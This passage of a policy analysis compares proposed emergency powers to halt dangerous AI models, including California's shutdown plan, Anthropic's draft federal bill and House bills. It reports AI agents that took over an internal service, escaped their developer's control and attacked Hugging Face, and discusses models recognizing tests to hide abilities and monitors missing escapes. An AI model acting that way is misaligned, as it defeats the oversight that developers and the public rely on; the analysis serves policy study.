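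Thresholds would also be more useful if they gave earlier notice. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes tracking the smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something very dangerous. To break into a well-defended network by itself, for example, a model might need to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, combine several such attacks, and change its plan when a defence blocks it. Apollo would group these skills into zones by how close they bring a model to an unacceptable risk.

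Under this proposal, developers would tell a government institute about each skill as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. The institute would guard information about more dangerous skills more closely, and would alert its counterparts in other countries. Companies could attach a safeguard to each zone. Because the early steps would lead to mild measures, developers would have less reason to avoid finding them.

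It is hard to know which skills are necessary. A model might reach the same result another way, such as by using a stolen password. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July with exposed credentials. A new model might also acquire several skills at once, leaving little time between the first alert and the last. Apollo proposes that recognized standards bodies eventually settle the list of skills but that the Frontier Model Forum lead the early work, so developers would again write the first draft.

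### Tests that a model recognizes

Even an independent test with a fixed threshold can mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it might then behave better than it would in real use or hide an ability. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, of which 2% were hazardous, a model that passed the test had about a 0.2% chance of being hazardous. Suppose that half of the hazardous models the test would have caught recognize the test and behave harmlessly. The test then catches 45% of hazardous models instead of 90%, and a model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being hazardous, not far below the 2% for an untested model. Repeating the test may not help, because the same models are likely to recognize it again.

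A model's awareness that it is being tested casts less doubt on worrying results than on reassuring ones. A model that completes a hacking task without cheating has shown that it can do so, but one that fails may be unable or unwilling. Awareness also doesn't always improve behaviour, and OpenAI's agents knew they were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face.

Apollo argues that evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, not only its answers. Evaluators could also study the model's ordinary work inside the company, where it has fewer cues that it is being tested. How much they learn would depend on how much of that work is monitored. If agents escape five separate times, monitors that cover a random 20% of runs and catch everything in them still have about a one-in-three chance of missing all five escapes (0.8⁵). At 80% coverage, the chance falls to about one in 3,000.

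## Proposed emergency powers: California's plan and Anthropic's draft bill

Better tests can warn a public authority of danger, but the authority also needs a lawful way to act on the warning. In June 2026 the US government used export law to do so. In July California's law gave officials no power to stop OpenAI's test, even if they had been told about it. Two proposals from that autumn would create a power for this purpose. Advisers to California's governor would let state officials stop a dangerous model immediately and defend the decision in court afterwards, while Anthropic's draft bill would require the federal government to persuade a judge first.

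### California's plan

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to gather experts and recommend changes to the law within two months. He asked them to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models and to define "critical safety incident" to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). Newsom released their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18.

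The central recommendation would let officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. The order would take effect immediately and stay in force during judicial review, though the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

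The developer would get the first chance to contain the problem. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the state would intervene only if there were a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the company couldn't or wouldn't act. The "switch" would be a set of rehearsed procedures for stopping training, disabling agents and cutting off access, with help from cloud providers. Independent bodies would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The state's report acknowledges that models already running on outsiders' servers are hard to stop, so the power would work much better on a hosted model like Fable 5 than on one whose weights anyone can download.

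Other recommendations would improve the evidence behind an order. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. Licensed evaluators would give the state unredacted findings. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the state might assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

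Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a further proposal that does not depend on an emergency. The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating a draft federal bill among members of Congress. The company has not published the bill, but Politico obtained a copy, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarizes Politico's account. The bill would bar the government from blocking a model unless the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon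 or a model evading its developer's control.

Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of one of these kinds, they would have 72 hours to report it to the department. Even if the department agreed with them, it would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to stop the model.

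| | California's plan | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Compelling evidence that a catastrophe is imminent, or that there is a serious risk of humans losing control | A foreseeable and imminent danger above the stated levels of damage or casualties |
| Who decides | State officials | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Court review | After the stop | Before the stop |
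| Measures | The least restrictive that removes the threat, up to a shutdown | An order blocking or suspending the model |
| Duration | Until the imminent danger has passed | No limit in published accounts |
| Inquiry afterwards | Yes, by the Office of Emergency Services | None in published accounts |
| Powers displaced | None | Other federal agencies' power to halt a model; state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |

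Neither design states how likely the harm must be. "Compelling" describes the quality of the proof, so officials could have compelling evidence that a disaster had a 5% chance of happening. A court would have to decide whether that chance was high enough.

The last row of the table may matter most to California. The draft's reported list of displaced state rules doesn't include emergency shutdowns, so the state might keep its power to stop a model. But it would probably lose the incident reports and audits it would use to decide when to stop one. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* finds this inconsistent with Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law.

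### Bills in Congress

House members had already introduced three bills that cover some of the same ground:

- **The FRONTIER Act** (July), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that the power covers development and internal use as well as deployment, and that a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination.
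- **The AI Kill Switch Act** (July), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow down or stop their most powerful systems. According to Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order either step after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
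- **The AI Incident Reporting Act** (June), also from Moran, would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity by models that the Commerce Department had designated. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists several precursors among the reportable events, including attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, the theft of model weights, and an ability to help attack critical infrastructure.

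The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are similar. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* gives the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft, 50 people and $1 billion. The bill would also displace new state obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act without asking a judge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

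The Kill Switch Act, as its sponsors describe it, has the lowest trigger, because a shutdown order could apply to any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Read literally, that is a capability threshold, so a model could meet it even while running safely under good safeguards. Several models on sale in 2026 arguably would. The sponsors probably have a narrower set of cases in mind, but the official using the power would decide which cases qualify.

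Moran's reporting bill and the criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose for escalating AI incidents also have low triggers, but a report is a far smaller burden than a shutdown.

None of these measures had a clear path to becoming law at the start of December. California's recommendations have no legal force, and state legislators could not introduce bills based on them until December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", according to Jefferson Public Radio. Anthropic's text was still an early, private draft on November 5, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, the latest status listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would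 let Washington block?* reported that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill.

Any federal bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. In September, ten House members from both parties called for a quick response to what they called "warning shots". But a day earlier, President Trump had argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

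### Before or after the stop

Whether officials should wait for a judge before stopping a model depends on how much harm could happen in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping the model costs its developer and users $10 million a day, a court needs three days to decide, and a warning of disaster has a 50% chance of being right. If the warning is right, a $1 billion disaster has a 10% chance of happening each day until someone stops the model. Waiting for the court then means an expected loss of about $136 million, while stopping the model for those three days costs $30 million. If the daily chance is only 1%, the expected loss from waiting is about $15 million, so officials should go to court first.

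Imminence is therefore a good reason for acting without a judge. Its absence is a much weaker reason for not acting at all, because a slow danger can be just as large. Yet Anthropic's draft requires imminence before a judge can grant an order. The government could seek an order against a danger that is days away, with little time for a hearing, but not against one that is six months away, when there is plenty of time.

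An evaluator might find in October that a model due for release in December gives expert help with a biological weapon. Anyone who used that help might need another year to make the weapon, so the developer could argue that the danger is not imminent. The Commerce Department could reply that the release is imminent and that nobody can reverse its effects once somebody has the instructions. The department has the better policy argument, but the phrase "imminent danger" leaves room for the developer's. California's second trigger, a serious risk of loss of human control, avoids part of the problem because it does not seem to require imminence. It would not help here, since the model would be under its user's control.

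Supporters of a high threshold can fairly answer that a shutdown hurts everyone who relies on the model, and that officials who could suspend a model for a distant danger would find such dangers too readily. These are good reasons to require imminent danger for a shutdown, but not to stop a judge from ordering something milder for a longer-term risk, such as delaying a release or blocking one kind of request.

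Prior approval can also be fast. Under federal procedural rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the emergency is serious enough, and the order normally expires within 14 days. If Anthropic's draft allowed this, the difference in speed between the two designs would shrink to a few hours. The judge would rule on a technical claim with only the government's evidence, but at least someone outside the department would have read it.

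### The Fable 5 finding

Amazon's report on Fable 5 concerned help with hacking, so it would have satisfied the part of Anthropic's draft bill that lists the causes of danger. The Commerce Department would also have needed to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of a billion-dollar attack or mass casualties. Amazon's finding alone would not have shown that, and the department had published no evidence that anyone planned to use the bypass. Anthropic would have told the judge that much weaker models offered the same help, and the judge would probably have refused the order.

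As reported, that comparison with other models leaves it unclear whether a judge should count all the danger from Fable or only the danger Fable adds. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a judge might stop Fable on the first reading but would not on the second. The second reading is better, since stopping Fable would remove only the danger it adds.

The government would have had a stronger case if it could have proved its reported suspicion that a China-linked group had access to Mythos 5. That would have shown that a capable attacker had a working tool, though not that an attack was close. It would also have concerned only Mythos and its list of users, so it would not by itself have justified stopping Fable.

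The draft bill might not have prevented the June order. The order was formally a licence requirement for foreign users, and government lawyers could argue that requiring a licence does not "suspend" anything. Anthropic could answer that the order had the same effect as a suspension, and that Congress meant to prevent such orders. To settle the point in advance, the bill would have to cover any measure that has the effect of a suspension.

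The finding would probably not have triggered California's plan either. Fable did what its users asked, so there was no loss of human control. The plan could therefore have applied only if the finding was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and an unpublished report of a narrow bypass falls well short of that. The requirement that the company can't or won't act is harder to assess, because the two sides dispute whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem.

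The plan's safeguards would have mattered most if officials had issued an order anyway. Anthropic would still have lost its product immediately, as it did in June. But a court could have examined the evidence, and officials would have had to explain why they did not choose a milder measure or spare Mythos 5.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July breach fits the causes in Anthropic's draft better than Fable did, since the agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. A judge could reasonably rule either way on the size of the danger. The actual damage was small, but the draft's test is risk, and nobody has measured how likely such agents are to become destructive.

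The draft may also not cover internal tests. Business Today describes a power to block a model's release or deployment, and Baker Botts describes one over its "release or use". Neither description clearly covers OpenAI's unreleased research model. Yet the draft would forbid other agencies from halting a model's "development, deployment or internal use". If the narrower description is accurate, no federal authority could have stopped an internal test, because the Commerce Department would lack the power and every other agency would be barred from using its own. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by expressly covering development and internal use.

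Timing is the biggest obstacle. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until July 20, a week after the attack ended, so a judge would have had no imminent danger to prevent unless OpenAI planned to resume. The time to act was July 5, when staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If a registered evaluator had been there and recognized an imminent risk that day, a report would have reached the department by July 8, leaving three days to get an order before the attack began. But an evaluator would have needed great foresight to see a billion-dollar danger in what looked like a security fault.

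Under California's plan, the same discovery is good evidence of a serious risk of loss of human control. However, the state would step in only if the company couldn't or wouldn't act, and OpenAI did act on July 5. Its repair was inadequate, but an official looking at it on July 6 would have seen a developer dealing with its problem. The trigger for a stop would therefore probably not have been met until July 8, when the agents were back on the internet without anyone knowing.

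The shorter reporting deadline would have helped more. A 48-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to tell the state about the July 5 discovery by July 7, the day it resumed its cyber tests. An official could then have asked why the agents had sought control of the service and whether the tests could wait. If OpenAI had refused to answer, the state would have had a much better case for a temporary order limited to ExploitGym. This assumes that legislators define loss of control broadly enough to include an internal takeover. Newsom's September order mentions only the attack itself, and a definition limited to events on that scale would require a report only after the attack had happened.

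Moran's bill shows how much the deadline matters. Seven days from July 5, a report would have been due on July 12, when the attack was already under way. A report on the internal scanning that staff noticed on June 27 would have been due on July 4, which was early enough, but only if OpenAI had seen the scanning as an attempt to evade oversight. The Commerce Department would also have had to designate the research model, which it may not have known about.

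### Abuse, favouritism and who writes the trigger

An official who can stop a model without anyone else's approval can also threaten to stop it to win other concessions. In June, Anthropic agreed to a list of broader promises while its best product was offline. A state government could misuse the power in the same way, and California's government has its own political interests. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and he released the recommendations as a rebuke to Trump in the same week that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI.

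Court review after the stop limits this risk but doesn't remove it. A developer might make concessions rather than spend a week offline waiting for a hearing. The inquiry after each order would discourage weak orders, but the Office of Emergency Services would conduct it after helping to prepare the plan. If the office also advises on the order, it would be investigating its own judgment. It would be better for an independent body to conduct the inquiry. A fixed expiry date for each order would also help, because officials would then have to justify keeping the model off the market, instead of the developer having to prove that the danger had passed.

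Anthropic has an obvious interest in making a stop difficult because it was the target of the only one so far. Its draft sets thresholds far above the damage in any incident that developers have disclosed, lets companies pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, and would cancel stricter state rules. These terms would suit most frontier developers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its own federal blueprint in June, which would write recent state laws into federal law and then prevent states from going further. The two rivals both want Washington to replace the states as regulator, probably because they share an interest in that outcome.

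Self-interest does not make the terms wrong, however. The 50-person and $1 billion figures come from California's law, and Obernolte and Trahan also chose them. A company that wanted no restraint could have kept quiet, since federal law then contained no power designed to stop a model. Anthropic's spokesperson told AFP that the draft lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", which is true, but only in extreme cases.

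The best reply is that the draft's safeguards against favouritism would protect a competitor from an administration friendly to Anthropic as much as they would protect Anthropic from a hostile one. These safeguards are fixed thresholds, a single responsible agency and an independent judge. In June 2026, Dario Amodei argued for a government power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against its use to favour one company over another.

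The judge is a weaker safeguard against favouritism than against bad evidence. A court hearing a request to suspend one model sees only the case against that model, so a department that wanted to punish one developer could bring a sound case against it while ignoring the same fault in another developer's model. The bill could address this by requiring the department to tell the judge how comparable models performed on the same tests. Under that requirement, a judge in June would have seen Anthropic's main argument before Fable went offline.
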